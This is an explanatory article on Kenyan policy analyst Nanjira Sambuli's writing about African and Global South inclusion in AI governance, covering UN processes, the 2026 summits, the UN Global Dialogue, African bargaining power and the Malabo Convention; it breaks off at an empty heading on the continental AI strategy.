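# Nanjira Sambuli on African and Global South participation in AI governance

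## Sambuli's work and approach to AI

Nanjira Sambuli is a Kenyan researcher and policy analyst who studies how digital technologies change government, the media, business and culture, especially in Africa and with particular attention to women. Since about 2021 Sambuli has also written and spoken on AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that guide how AI is built and used. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most powerful AI systems. People in the Global South live with those systems but have had little part in writing the rules for them. The term covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, including Kenya, though some writers prefer "Global Majority". Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argue in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that international AI governance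 builds in the assumptions of the better-resourced Global North and must account for a wider range of harms. Sambuli asks what it would take for African states, civil society and researchers to have a real say.

### From iHub to the Carnegie Endowment

Sambuli writes about the Kenyan internet from first-hand experience. The country's first fibre-optic cable went live in 2009, two years after the launch of the mobile-money service M-PESA, and blogging took off. In 2011 bloggers founded the Bloggers Association of Kenya. In *In Tech We Trust?* (2023), an essay for the Kenyan online magazine The Elephant, Sambuli recalled those years as a time when "we blogged our visions, observations, frustrations, hopes and more".

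Sambuli worked in the research department of iHub, a Nairobi technology hub that has helped launch more than 450 companies, according to *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* (Mkalama and Ragnet, 2025). Sambuli wrote in *New Scholar Spotlight* (2021), a self-introduction, that the work at iHub challenged the usual narratives about innovation in Africa. At the World Wide Web Foundation, an advocacy group co-founded by web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, Sambuli led the campaigning on digital equality, focusing on gender in technology policy.

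Sambuli's later career involves two separate organizations named Carnegie, which are easily confused because Andrew Carnegie founded both. The older is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that dates to 1910, according to the New World Encyclopedia. Sambuli joined it in 2021. PMAC's conference biography, *Nanjira Sambuli*, lists the first post there as fellow, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Nanjira Sambuli* page now lists the title as nonresident scholar in the Technology and International Affairs Program.

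The other is the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which began in 1914 as the Church Peace Union (Carnegie Council, 2014). Most of the AI material is connected with the Council. It published transcripts of two online sessions on AI governance that Sambuli co-chaired in 2021 and, later that year, Sambuli's essay on multistakeholder initiatives. It also ran the *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* from 2019 to 2024, with Sambuli on the board of advisors. That role has ended, although the Carnegie Endowment's biography still describes it in the present tense.

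### The UN panel on digital cooperation

Before either Carnegie role, Sambuli saw an attempt at global technology governance from the inside. Following it takes three terms.

In a multilateral process, states negotiate and decide. One example is the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 and which started work on a UN scientific panel on AI, as Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recounts. In a multistakeholder process, governments, international organisations, companies and civil society all take part. The standard example is the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN convenes to discuss internet policy. Soft law consists of principles, codes and standards that guide conduct without being legally binding, such as the eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that a UN group of government experts proposed in 2015. States can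 produce either soft law or binding law, but a multistakeholder body can produce only soft law unless governments choose to legislate what it drafts.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation on 12 July 2018 (IISD, 2019). Melinda Gates and Alibaba's Jack Ma co-chaired it. Three of the 20 members came from sub-Saharan Africa: Sambuli, then senior policy manager at the Web Foundation; Bogolo Kenewendo, a minister in Botswana; and Akaliza Keza Ntwari, a Rwandan entrepreneur. Over nine months, the panel and its staff consulted more than 4,000 people, who by the UN's count represented 104 states, 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations, among others.

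In its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the panel found six gaps in existing arrangements. Digital questions ranked low on political agendas. Separate institutions each handled a piece of the same problem. Reliable data was scarce (estimates of the AI market in 2025 ran from $60 billion to $17 trillion), and governments, companies and civil society distrusted one another. The other two gaps bear directly on Africa. Technical and standard-setting bodies often left out small and developing countries, and even invited groups "may lack the capacity to participate effectively and meaningfully". There were also too many forums. The panel put the number of mechanisms at over a thousand, with no simple entry point for a country or organisation on a small budget.

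The panel then offered three alternative designs for something better, and did not choose among them.

The most conservative option, the Internet Governance Forum Plus, would keep the existing forum and add what it lacked. An advisory group would pick each year's priority issues. A "cooperation accelerator" would connect institutions already working on the same problem. Someone who saw a gap in regulation could take it to a "policy incubator", which would check whether existing rules covered it and, if not, form a group to draft a proposal for governments or other decision-making bodies. A help desk would direct governments to advice on, say, drafting a law.

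Distributed co-governance borrows from the bodies that manage the internet's technical workings, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Anyone with a stake in an issue could form a network, write a norm and publish it. Governments could then turn that norm into law, or ignore it. The attraction is speed, since drafting need not wait for agreement on enforcement. But the panel warned that the technical bodies it was copying draw on "relatively homogenous expert communities", so the design would need a much broader membership.

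The third design, the digital commons architecture, draws on the law of the sea and similar regimes, in which states treat certain spaces as a shared inheritance. A UN agency, a consortium or a multistakeholder forum would lead each track of work, such as AI in agriculture and health. Working groups would learn from practice, and an annual meeting would turn the lessons into guidance.

For a small state, the three designs have much in common. None would itself make binding rules, and all three depend on people regularly taking part in networks, tracks or advisory groups. The panel wrote that each would need specific mechanisms to secure equitable participation by developing countries, but it gave little detail beyond trust funds, some separate discussion tracks and geographical balance in appointments. It did more to address the capacity problem in another recommendation, which proposed regional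 help desks that bodies such as the African Union could lead. These would offer research, training and advice to governments, small firms and civil society.

The panel wanted people to be able to explain the decisions of autonomous AI systems and to answer for their use. It also wanted the systems audited and certified against engineering and ethical standards, and said that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines".

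These are the panel's proposals and do not show what Sambuli personally favoured, since the members did not agree on every recommendation or on the shape of the three designs. Sambuli claims only to have pushed for more diverse narratives about technology and sustainable development while on the panel. Guterres based the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020 on the panel's report, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. A speaker in Digital Watch's *Process coordination* also traced the office of the UN's technology envoy to the panel.

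### What technology depends on

In the essay *In Tech We Trust?*, Sambuli recalls taking the invitation to join the panel as a sign that officials had finally begun to see technology as something societies shape, and not only as something that arrives and transforms them. The rest of the essay attacks the older hope, which Sambuli calls techsolutionism, that a digital tool will fix a social problem. Development agencies have attached this hope to each new wave of technology, from mobile phones "for development" through blockchain to AI.

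Sambuli's main example is the Integrated Financial Management Information System (IFMIS), a Kenyan government accounting system introduced in ministries in 2003 to make public spending orderly and traceable. The Auditor General's office examined the years 2010 to 2014 and credited the government with commitment to the project. But it also found that officials responsible for overseeing spending, including the Auditor General and the Controller of Budget, had been only minimally involved. Nobody had carried out a risk assessment, and the government had bought KSh200.66 million of equipment for the counties without first asking users what they needed. The system had duplicate users, passwords that never expired and no encryption, and the asset register did not show who was using it. Sambuli links these omissions to the National Youth Service scandal, in which up to KSh1.4 billion disappeared,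 and to the small suppliers who were still unpaid years later.

Sambuli concludes from this that whether technology delivers on any promise "is wholly dependent on the human processes that generate it". The planners of 2004 partly recognised this when their strategy called for people with the right skills and attitudes, but they treated that as a matter for training courses. Sambuli replies that training does not address motive, and that no design, however good, can overcome officials who intend to steal.

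IFMIS supports much of this. Kenya needed someone with the authority and the will to bring the auditors in more than it needed cleverer software. But "wholly" is too strong, because encryption and access controls are technology too, and a better-built system would have made theft harder. Sambuli's own account of M-PESA and the mobile internet is also evidence against it, since they spread through Kenya almost overnight and gave ordinary people new ways to organise and speak without waiting for cleaner government. It is more defensible to claim that a digital system does not provide the accountability its buyers lack. Sambuli also suggests that the scandal fed young Kenyans' apathy before the 2022 election, but presents this as an opinion and cites no survey.

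The essay hardly mentions AI, but it draws a distinction that can be extended to AI. Sambuli separates governing *with* technology, as Kenya tried to do through IFMIS, from the governance *of* technology, meaning who controls the tools themselves. Her example is social media, where Kenyans built livelihoods on platforms whose owners can change an algorithm at will and do not answer to Kenyan law. A ministry that buys an AI service from abroad could face both problems at once, with weak oversight at home and no control over the supplier. This last point is an inference from the essay, but a natural one, since *New Scholar Spotlight* had already named AI among the technologies that enthusiasts oversell and had insisted that nobody develops or deploys technology in a vacuum.

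Sambuli addressed AI directly in a 2024 survey series in which MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts to agree or disagree with set statements. Sambuli neither agreed nor disagreed that organisations are expanding their risk management enough to cope with AI. In the answer on MIT Sloan Management Review's site, Sambuli first asked how AI risk is "markedly different" from the other risks of digital technology, then said that large companies are the most likely to have the capacity to expand their risk management. According to Sambuli, the micro, small and medium-sized firms that make up most organisations in many economies may have no risk team and no money to hire outside help, and are likely to put cybersecurity and data protection first. Sambuli added that some AI risks may already appear in these firms' ordinary digital risk assessments under other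 names.

This is practical advice for a small firm in Nairobi. If the risks overlap, better security and data protection already address part of the AI problem without a new department. But the overlap is incomplete. Yi Zeng, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave an example three years earlier at a session Sambuli moderated, which the Carnegie Council transcribed as *ICGAI* (2021). Zeng said a company can easily delete a person's records from a database but can hardly remove what a trained model has already learned from them. A firm with a sound data protection policy could still overlook this problem. Zeng's example begins to answer Sambuli's question and does not refute her, since she did not assert that AI is nothing new.

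The second statement was that international codes and standards on responsible AI are now aligned well enough for global companies to apply them. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, 72% of the panel disagreed. Sambuli again chose the middle, but her reasons differed from most panellists'. Several blamed missing definitions or differences of culture and law. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, for example, noted that the standards bodies have no agreed meaning for "fairness" or "safety". Sambuli granted that the flurry of initiatives looks like alignment at a glance, but saw "fierce geopolitical competition" in how the codes are put to use, and concluded that "the technological is political". If she is right, agreeing on definitions will not settle much, because rival powers will interpret them to their own advantage.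 Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai, among those who took the opposite view, called waiting for perfect alignment a cop-out, since global companies cope with conflicting rules all the time. Both can be right, because Shah is talking about what companies can do now and Sambuli about who gets to interpret the rules.

### The main texts and talks

Sambuli's direct statements on AI governance are few and mostly short. Beside them stand writings on African digital policy, among them a paper with Diana Sang and Jane Munga on digital public infrastructure, the shared identity, payment and similar systems on which other services run. In order of date, the main items are:

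- June 2019: *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, the UN panel's collective report.
- March and April 2021: two online sessions of the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which Sambuli co-chaired with Michael Møller, a former UN under-secretary-general. The Carnegie Council (2021) published both transcripts.
- 12 July 2021: *New Scholar Spotlight*, on joining the Carnegie Endowment.
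- 15 September 2021: the essay for the Carnegie Council, *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), Sambuli's most direct treatment of who takes part in AI governance.
- 3 May 2023: *In Tech We Trust?*
- 24 May 2023: "Why US Tech Giants Need Africa", with Nate Allen, which appears on Project Syndicate's *Nanjira Sambuli* page.
- 2024: the two answers for MIT Sloan Management Review.
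- April 2025: a TED talk on AI and African ethical traditions, by the date in They Say / I Blog's *AI for all* (2026). TED's daily podcast released it on 4 February 2026 as *What ancestral intelligence can teach us about AI*.

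## What meaningful inclusion in global AI governance requires

In the September 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, Sambuli calls multistakeholder initiatives promising but complains that they struggle to achieve "meaningful inclusion". She does not define the phrase, but her examples suggest it means participation that can change the agenda or the outcome, rather than an invitation to attend.

Sambuli starts by noting that multistakeholder groups have often worked well on narrow technical standards, as at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It was natural to borrow the model for ethics, rights and development, but people bring rival political ideas to those subjects, and technical tests can't settle their differences.

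### Five ways of falling short

Sambuli first objects that stakeholders are not equal. Organisers usually sort participants into international organisations, governments, companies and civil society, and treat inclusion as achieved once each category has someone in it. So the governments in a "global" initiative may all be Western. Big technology firms speak for business, although a small firm may know its own market better, and large international NGOs with offices in capital cities speak for people they rarely meet. Sambuli added that such initiatives typically leave out China too. That point is now dated, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*.

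Taking part also takes time, money and staff. Sambuli put the number of soft-law mechanisms in technology governance at around 600 (the UN panel's figure of over a thousand covered digital cooperation more widely). Spending one working day on each of the 600 would take one person more than two years. A large company can divide the work among a department, but for a small organisation, just choosing which initiatives to join can be a full-time job.

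Meaningful inclusion also depends on who funds participation. Whoever convenes an initiative defines the issues and chooses the participants. If a company also pays for governments and civil society groups to attend, they are unlikely to oppose it strongly, and a varied group can end up "all pushing the same line". Sambuli names no initiative where this happened, so the argument rests on incentives, though it is plausible. It is also in tension with the complaint about cost, because the obvious remedy, paying for people to attend, increases their dependence unless the funder has no stake in the result.

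Many forums also lack power, and their organisers often leave it unclear whether participants are there to advise or to decide. Sambuli's example is the Internet Governance Forum, which many regard as a talking shop. Because such a forum cannot enforce anything, powerful governments and companies can move to a friendlier venue or make the real decisions somewhere exclusive, such as Davos. The groups with the fewest resources then use them on a forum where those decisions aren't made.

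Finally, nobody has worked out how multistakeholder and multilateral processes relate. Many states left out of multistakeholder initiatives would rather negotiate as states. Their diplomats already know the procedures, which makes it easier to take part, and they may see the results as more legitimate. Sambuli allows that everyone can claim to represent people: governments through elections, civil society through donations, and companies through their customers. (The claim is weak for a government that nobody freely elected.) But only states have the authority to implement and enforce what a process produces. The preference for negotiating as states persists. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to pace the most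 advanced AI but warned against turning pacing into "a new form of gatekeeping".

Sambuli concludes that both kinds of process have a role and that the challenge is to fit them together. This is the closest the essay comes to a remedy, and it is only a general direction. Sambuli identifies unequal stakeholders, the cost of taking part, the influence of money and the lack of power as problems, but doesn't say how to solve them. Some solutions are easy to infer, such as inviting local groups, funding them independently and announcing at the start whether a forum advises or decides, but Sambuli does not propose them in the essay.

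### The April 2021 session

Five months before the essay, Sambuli co-chaired an online session on "meaningful inclusivity" in AI governance. She moderated the first panel and gave no speech, so her views come through mainly in her questions in the transcript the Carnegie Council published. She told Cordel Green, head of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, that including young people usually means "having them in the room but not at the decision-making table". When Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Sambuli asked what powers it would have and who would hold them. He listed groups to bring together but did not quite answer her question. She closed the panel by describing a kind of governance that "goes beyond governments but is enforced by governments", which is close to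 the essay's conclusion.

Trisha Ray, then at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, gave the most concrete account of what keeps people out. Ray said that the design of many international forums favours whoever has the most resources. The barriers include the language of the proceedings and the funding and infrastructure needed for a sustained presence, which is much harder to pay for than one air ticket. Language is also a problem in the technology itself. Universities had been working for some twenty years to digitise the script of Bengali, Ray's mother tongue and one of the world's most widely spoken languages, and a recent study had found that African languages did badly in audits of online datasets. The people who struggle to follow the proceedings may well be the ones AI systems serve worst. Ray's account adds language to the barriers listed in Sambuli's essay.

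The panel disagreed about how far to rely on the multilateral system, a question Sambuli would later leave open. Eileen Donahoe of Stanford University said that "multilateralism is no longer going to cut it" and that civil society had to be present. Green also doubted the multilateral system, pointing to the distribution of vaccines. Lagumdžija answered that nobody could do without governments.

Beeban Kidron, a speaker on the second panel, offered an example of inclusion that worked. Her 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, helped draft a UN document on how those rights apply in the digital environment. The drafters held 69 workshops in 27 countries with more than 700 children, and Kidron said the children's views went into the text. Her account calls for some caution because she was describing her own organisation's work. Still, the method avoids two of the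 problems Sambuli raises. The organisers bore the cost by going to the participants, and the document had some authority because it interprets a convention that, by Kidron's count, 196 countries have signed.

The session itself had gaps in representation. Wendell Wallach, one of its organisers, admitted at the end that nobody had spoken for the young people everyone kept mentioning. None of the five speakers on Sambuli's panel represented an African institution.

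### From the UN's count to New Delhi

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, quantified the exclusion Sambuli had described. It examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At the time, seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, and 118, mainly in the Global South, were party to none. These figures measure membership, which is easier to change than influence.

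The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South. It was open to the public. More than 100 countries took part, and about 90 signed the final declaration. But Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, a digital policy organisation for eastern and southern Africa, found that only two African heads of state attended, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, while Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. Eleven African countries endorsed the declaration, about a fifth of the continent's countries.

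Nalwoga infers that the organisers either consulted Africans too little or chose an agenda that did not suit them. The number is consistent with either explanation, but also with some governments having had no one available to attend or to approve the text. Nalwoga does list limited money for regular attendance among Africa's difficulties, which supports Sambuli's point about cost.

The Indian government set the agenda, partly through working groups. Rwanda co-chaired the one on human capital, so at least one African state helped with the preparations. Civil society had a smaller role. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, write that the organisers gave civil society space without negotiating the terms. The organisers excluded civil society entirely on the day the prime minister addressed visiting leaders and company bosses.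 Hickok and colleagues, who ran a side event for over 400 people at the summit, call the pattern a "participation paradox", in which civil society is invited to speak on more and more panels but still has almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions.

The declaration is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it, and nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories keep to it. The summits have no permanent secretariat and each host starts afresh, so a small organisation cannot plan or raise money several years ahead. Two of the problems Sambuli identifies are linked here, because a forum without a permanent institution is both weak and expensive to follow.

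### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN responded to the 118 by inviting everyone to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set it up by consensus in 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. On its website, the UN promised every country "a seat at the table".

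Not every country took part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* counts all 193 member states as participants, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, and EJIL: Talk! counts nearly 170. On those lower figures, some 25 to 30 governments stayed away. The totals do not show how many African governments came. The United States' absence mattered more than most. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it stayed out of the event or at its margins.

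Taking part was harder for people outside government than the invitation suggested. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the organisers to help participants from the Global South obtain visas, to confirm speakers properly, and to stop changing panels in the two weeks before the event. They also asked for a way to contribute for people who could not travel or did not get a chance to speak, and found that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. Sambuli and Ray described the same burdens, including the paperwork. But civil society had more access than in New Delhi. A representative of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network with members in over 60 countries, gave a keynote in the governmental segment (APC, 2026).

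Two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the Dialogue and ran its agenda. The co-chairs spent months consulting governments and others on the themes and on how the Dialogue should work. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, Aneja and Gupta report, and civil society sent more than any other group. Asia and Africa also hold more than half of the UN's seats, so their share of the suggestions was roughly in proportion. It is less clear how the suggestions were used. At a meeting straight after the Dialogue, participants asked for more transparency about how the organisers shaped the agenda, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

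Some of it seems to have been included in the co-chairs' conclusions in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which state that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI, not just access to it. But Aneja and Gupta write that military AI and domestic surveillance hardly came up.

The statements governments made in Geneva are also the best evidence for Sambuli's view that neither kind of process is enough alone. The Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, includes African states. According to EJIL: Talk!, the bloc's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, wanted human rights at the centre of everything. A purely multilateral process would have included the views of Global South governments but left out much of what their citizens' organisations were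 asking for.

The Dialogue cannot enforce anything, but its next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may produce a firmer outcome. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations to agree "common understandings" on priorities, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Because those consultations are intergovernmental, the Dialogue may gain influence at the stage where civil society has the weakest claim to take part.

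### The ITU commission

Days before the Dialogue, on 2 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, a very different kind of body with forty members. The ITU appointed Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as a co-chair. Namibia, Nigeria and Togo each have their digital minister on it, and the African Union has its infrastructure and energy commissioner. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Jane Munga (2026), who has written with Sambuli on digital public infrastructure, calculates that Africa has the largest contingent of policymakers on the commission. She sees an opening for the African members to coordinate and shape the agenda early.

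The commission is a real but narrow opening. Munga describes its members as coming from government, business and international organisations, and does not mention civil society. The telecoms company MTN has a place, but a village internet cooperative or a data workers' union would have to rely on a minister to speak for it, an arrangement Sambuli objects to. The commission's job is to identify "pathways", and it has no power to make anyone follow them.

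Its predecessor, the Broadband Commission, shows the limits of recommendations. In fifteen years it made more than seventy and helped start a project connecting schools to the internet, but it missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online. According to ITU figures, just 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

Munga also worries that too many meetings are held at once. In July the commission, the Dialogue, the UN's scientific panel on AI and the older World Summit on the Information Society all met in Geneva with overlapping agendas. Holding them together saves on flights, but a two-person delegation cannot attend all four at the same time.

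### The case for smaller groups

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that including so many states is the problem, because a few states are home to the companies that build the most powerful AI, and a few can agree faster than 193. The summits offer some support for this view. At Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate as a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The New Delhi summit, with about 90 signatories, produced no new coalition of states, according to Research ICT Africa. Lagumdžija's own model was also slow to establish. The UN set up an atomic energy commission in 1946, disbanded it six years later, and had a working agency only in 1957. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), which supports the Dialogue, acknowledges that the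 Dialogue's inclusivity makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

Sambuli's main texts do not discuss this trade-off between speed and breadth, but her point about enforcement partly addresses it. Ten governments can promise to test the models their own companies build, but only Togo's government can supervise how a hospital in Lomé uses one, and it has little reason to apply rules it had no part in writing.

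Small groups can also include poorer countries. The 2025 Paris summit produced a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI with just eleven governments, including Kenya and Morocco. Brookings reports that France brought Kenya and Egypt into the discussions at a smaller meeting in 2026, though Sambuli complains that in such cases the host chooses the guests. The leading AI powers also do not reliably agree with each other. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration that 61 countries accepted. The argument for small groups is strong when producers are agreeing on how to test their own models, but not when countries that import AI will have to carry out the rules.

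### Inclusion without a change in power

Two civil society coalitions from the Global South, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made a harsher criticism in a July 2026 joint statement published by CIPESA (2026). They say a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have no power over what gets built. The coalitions argue that the many summits on AI governance have failed to address any of this. Even a fully inclusive summit could fail in the same way. Aneja and Gupta add that the Dialogue took for granted that more access to AI is good. A country could therefore gain a say in how fast AI arrives without ever getting to ask who profits from it.

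The coalitions still sought to take part, however. They had sent written submissions to the Dialogue in April, and addressed their demands to it, including a moratorium on high-risk uses such as remote biometric recognition and a publicly owned computing facility open to researchers from developing countries. Sambuli's essay is also compatible with their criticism. She never held that attendance was enough, and her passages on money and on powerless forums explain how a diverse group of participants can still change nothing.

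The criticism is a stronger objection to the hope that controlling the agenda would be enough. A forum that cannot bind companies will not redistribute their data centres, whoever sets its agenda. Aneja and Gupta suggest that, without waiting for powerful states to consent, the Dialogue could equip governments with tools to use at home, such as disclosure requirements, public purchasing standards and incident reporting systems. A ministry could then refuse to buy from a supplier that will not explain its product, provided the ministry has someone who can judge the explanation and another supplier to buy from.

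## Capacity and bargaining power of African states

Sambuli has argued that African governments have more choice of supplier than they use, because foreign powers and companies are competing for their markets. The argument is spread across two articles on digital technology, neither of which discusses AI. In the first months of the war in Ukraine, Sambuli (2022), in *Africa is a strategic techno-geopolitical theatre*, warned African policymakers against letting rival powers use the continent as a battleground. A year later, Allen and Sambuli (2023), in an article that IPS Journal ran as *Why US tech giants need Africa*, told American companies why they should take African interests seriously.

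### What outsiders want and what governments can ask

The argument starts from demand, since technology markets elsewhere are filling up while most Africans are still offline and the continent's population may grow from 1.4 billion in 2023 to 2.5 billion by 2050. China's Digital Silk Road, the United States' Build Back Better World and the European Union's Global Gateway all included promises for African digital projects. Google spent $1 billion on Equiano, an undersea cable from Western Europe to South Africa, and Meta backed another, 2Africa, with landings in 15 African countries.

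Nobody has won this competition outright. Allen and Sambuli found that Chinese companies led in telecoms hardware and American companies in software, operating systems and search. Price also matters. The Chinese company Transsion sold phones for as little as $20, when the cheapest iPhone 14 cost $799, nearly half of sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person.

In her 2022 article, Sambuli urges governments to look hard at the terms on which foreigners provide access, but she does not list specific demands. Her article with Allen comes closer to doing so. African governments want companies to store Africans' data in Africa, and they worry about companies hiring away the best local engineers. Content moderators in Nairobi have gone to court over traumatic work and low pay. On data storage, Sambuli and Allen cite studies for the Internet Society which found that keeping internet traffic local in Nigeria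 and Kenya cut prices and delays. This support is weaker than it looks, because routing traffic locally is different from requiring companies to store data locally. Sambuli and Allen acknowledge that data storage laws can be costly and can help governments violate civil rights.

Their best example of leverage is Nigeria's seven-month ban on Twitter, imposed in 2021. To get the ban lifted, Twitter promised to set up an office in Nigeria, pay tax there and work with the country's security services. So a large African state can win concessions from an American platform. But a year earlier Sambuli had cited the same ban as an example of ordinary people suffering while the powerful fight, and Twitter's cooperation with the security services could make it easier to watch critics. Nigeria is also Africa's most populous country, and a company would lose much less by leaving a smaller one such as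 Togo.

The article also gives a contrary example. For years Facebook ignored criminal groups that used it to lure Africans into domestic servitude, and it acted only when another American company, Apple, threatened to drop its apps.

### What stops governments from bargaining

Sambuli puts much of the blame on African governments. They tax digital transactions heavily and pass cybersecurity laws that punish people for "insulting" presidents, when they could be building up their defences against attack. She calls this "lazy and outdated analog policy posturing" and says it distracts from securing control over the infrastructure.

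During the war in Ukraine, Google and Meta decided on their own what Russian state media and users could publish. Sambuli points out that in Africa the same companies may own the cables as well as the platforms. A government that has not settled terms with these companies in advance will have little say in the next crisis.

Her account of the obstacle is only partly convincing. Nigeria bargained effectively while restricting speech, so repression does not always weaken a government's bargaining position. But it does affect what the government bargains for. If officials use their leverage to obtain security cooperation, citizens gain little.

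The rivalry has since extended to AI. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes China and the United States competing for influence on the continent by supporting AI capacity in different ways. In Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, says young Kenyans are the world's leading users of ChatGPT. Those users give Kenya some bargaining power, though less than their number suggests if most of them use it for free.

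### Building on existing systems

Sang, Munga and Sambuli (2025) offer a practical counterpart to these articles in *Digital Public Infrastructure*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. They object to selling these systems to African governments as a finished package, as though nothing were there already. About 85% of African countries have national identity systems with digital features. Uganda's data exchange platform started with twelve government bodies and now connects more than 130 public and private organisations. They also ask whether a country where everyone uses mobile money needs a new payment system or should improve the one it has.

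They make five recommendations. Governments should write national rules for these systems, and connect old and new systems at home and across borders. Builders should favour local products that draw on young people's talent. Policymakers should close the gaps in electricity and internet access, and train people to run the systems, especially in the public sector. The long-term aim is an "African stack", a common framework that businesses and governments across the continent could build on, but it is a long way off. Of 31 instant payment systems assessed in 2024, none was fully inclusive, and the pan-African one did not meet even the minimum criteria.

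Open standards can strengthen a government's bargaining position by lowering the cost of changing supplier. If its own staff understand the system, the government can replace one company's product without rebuilding everything around it. The authors warn that without such staff, the infrastructure could create a new dependence on outside experts and money. They also want ministries to win over middle-ranking and junior officials, whom planners tend to overlook but whose support can determine whether a project succeeds.

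The paper cites AI as a reason to expect rising demand for electricity on a continent where 43% of people had none in 2022, but it is not an AI policy. Even so, a government with a working data exchange and rules on consent could decide which public records an AI company may use, and on what conditions. It would still have to get the chips and models from elsewhere.

### The Malabo Convention

Small states could make up for small markets by negotiating together, and the African Union (AU), which has 55 members, is the obvious place to do so. But this can be slow. Officials drafted the AU's first binding agreement on digital matters, the Malabo Convention, in 2011, and the AU adopted it in 2014, but it needed fifteen ratifications and entered into force only on 8 June 2023. The convention covers cybersecurity, cybercrime, electronic transactions and data protection, and states that ratify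 it must bring their laws into line. According to the Council of Europe's *Data protection as an enabler for international cooperation on cybercrime*, its entry into force made it the only binding regional treaty on data protection outside Europe.

A month later, Sambuli and the law professor Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo hosted an online discussion of the Malabo Convention (invitation in KICTANet, *Virtual Roundtable on Malabo Convention's Implications for African Digital Financial Systems*, 2023). *Continental Cyber Security Policymaking* (Sambuli, Ifeanyi-Ajufo and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion and reports the panellists' views, not Sambuli's own.

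Moctar Yedaly had coordinated the Malabo Convention at the AU and later, as a minister in Mauritania, helped secure the fifteenth ratification. He and Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, who chairs the AU's group of cybersecurity experts, blamed the delay on bureaucracy and ignorance. Many government representatives did not know that the treaty let them opt out of provisions that worried them. Ajijola added that Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime had also taken years, though it entered into force three years after adoption, compared with nine for Malabo.

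By then the treaty was dated, because its drafters had written the section on electronic commerce with government services in mind, before mobile money came to dominate African digital finance. The panellists agreed that the treaty needed updating, perhaps through guidance notes and protocols, since more specific wording in its text was unlikely to win consensus. David Satola of the World Bank thought the treaty could help African states take common positions in negotiations such as those on a UN cybercrime treaty.

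Common positions matter because rivalry among outsiders can also split African states. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) describes external powers as doing more to divide African cybersecurity policy than to assist it. This is a problem for Sambuli's argument, because an offer that gives one government a choice may draw it away from its neighbours.

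African states passed national cybercrime laws faster than they ratified the Malabo Convention. CIPIT's *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* cites a UN count of 39 African countries with cybercrime legislation. Some of those laws support Sambuli's 2022 complaint. The International Press Institute's *Malabo at 10* (2024) notes that authoritarian governments have used cyber laws passed since 2014 against journalists and civic groups.

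### The Continental AI Strategy

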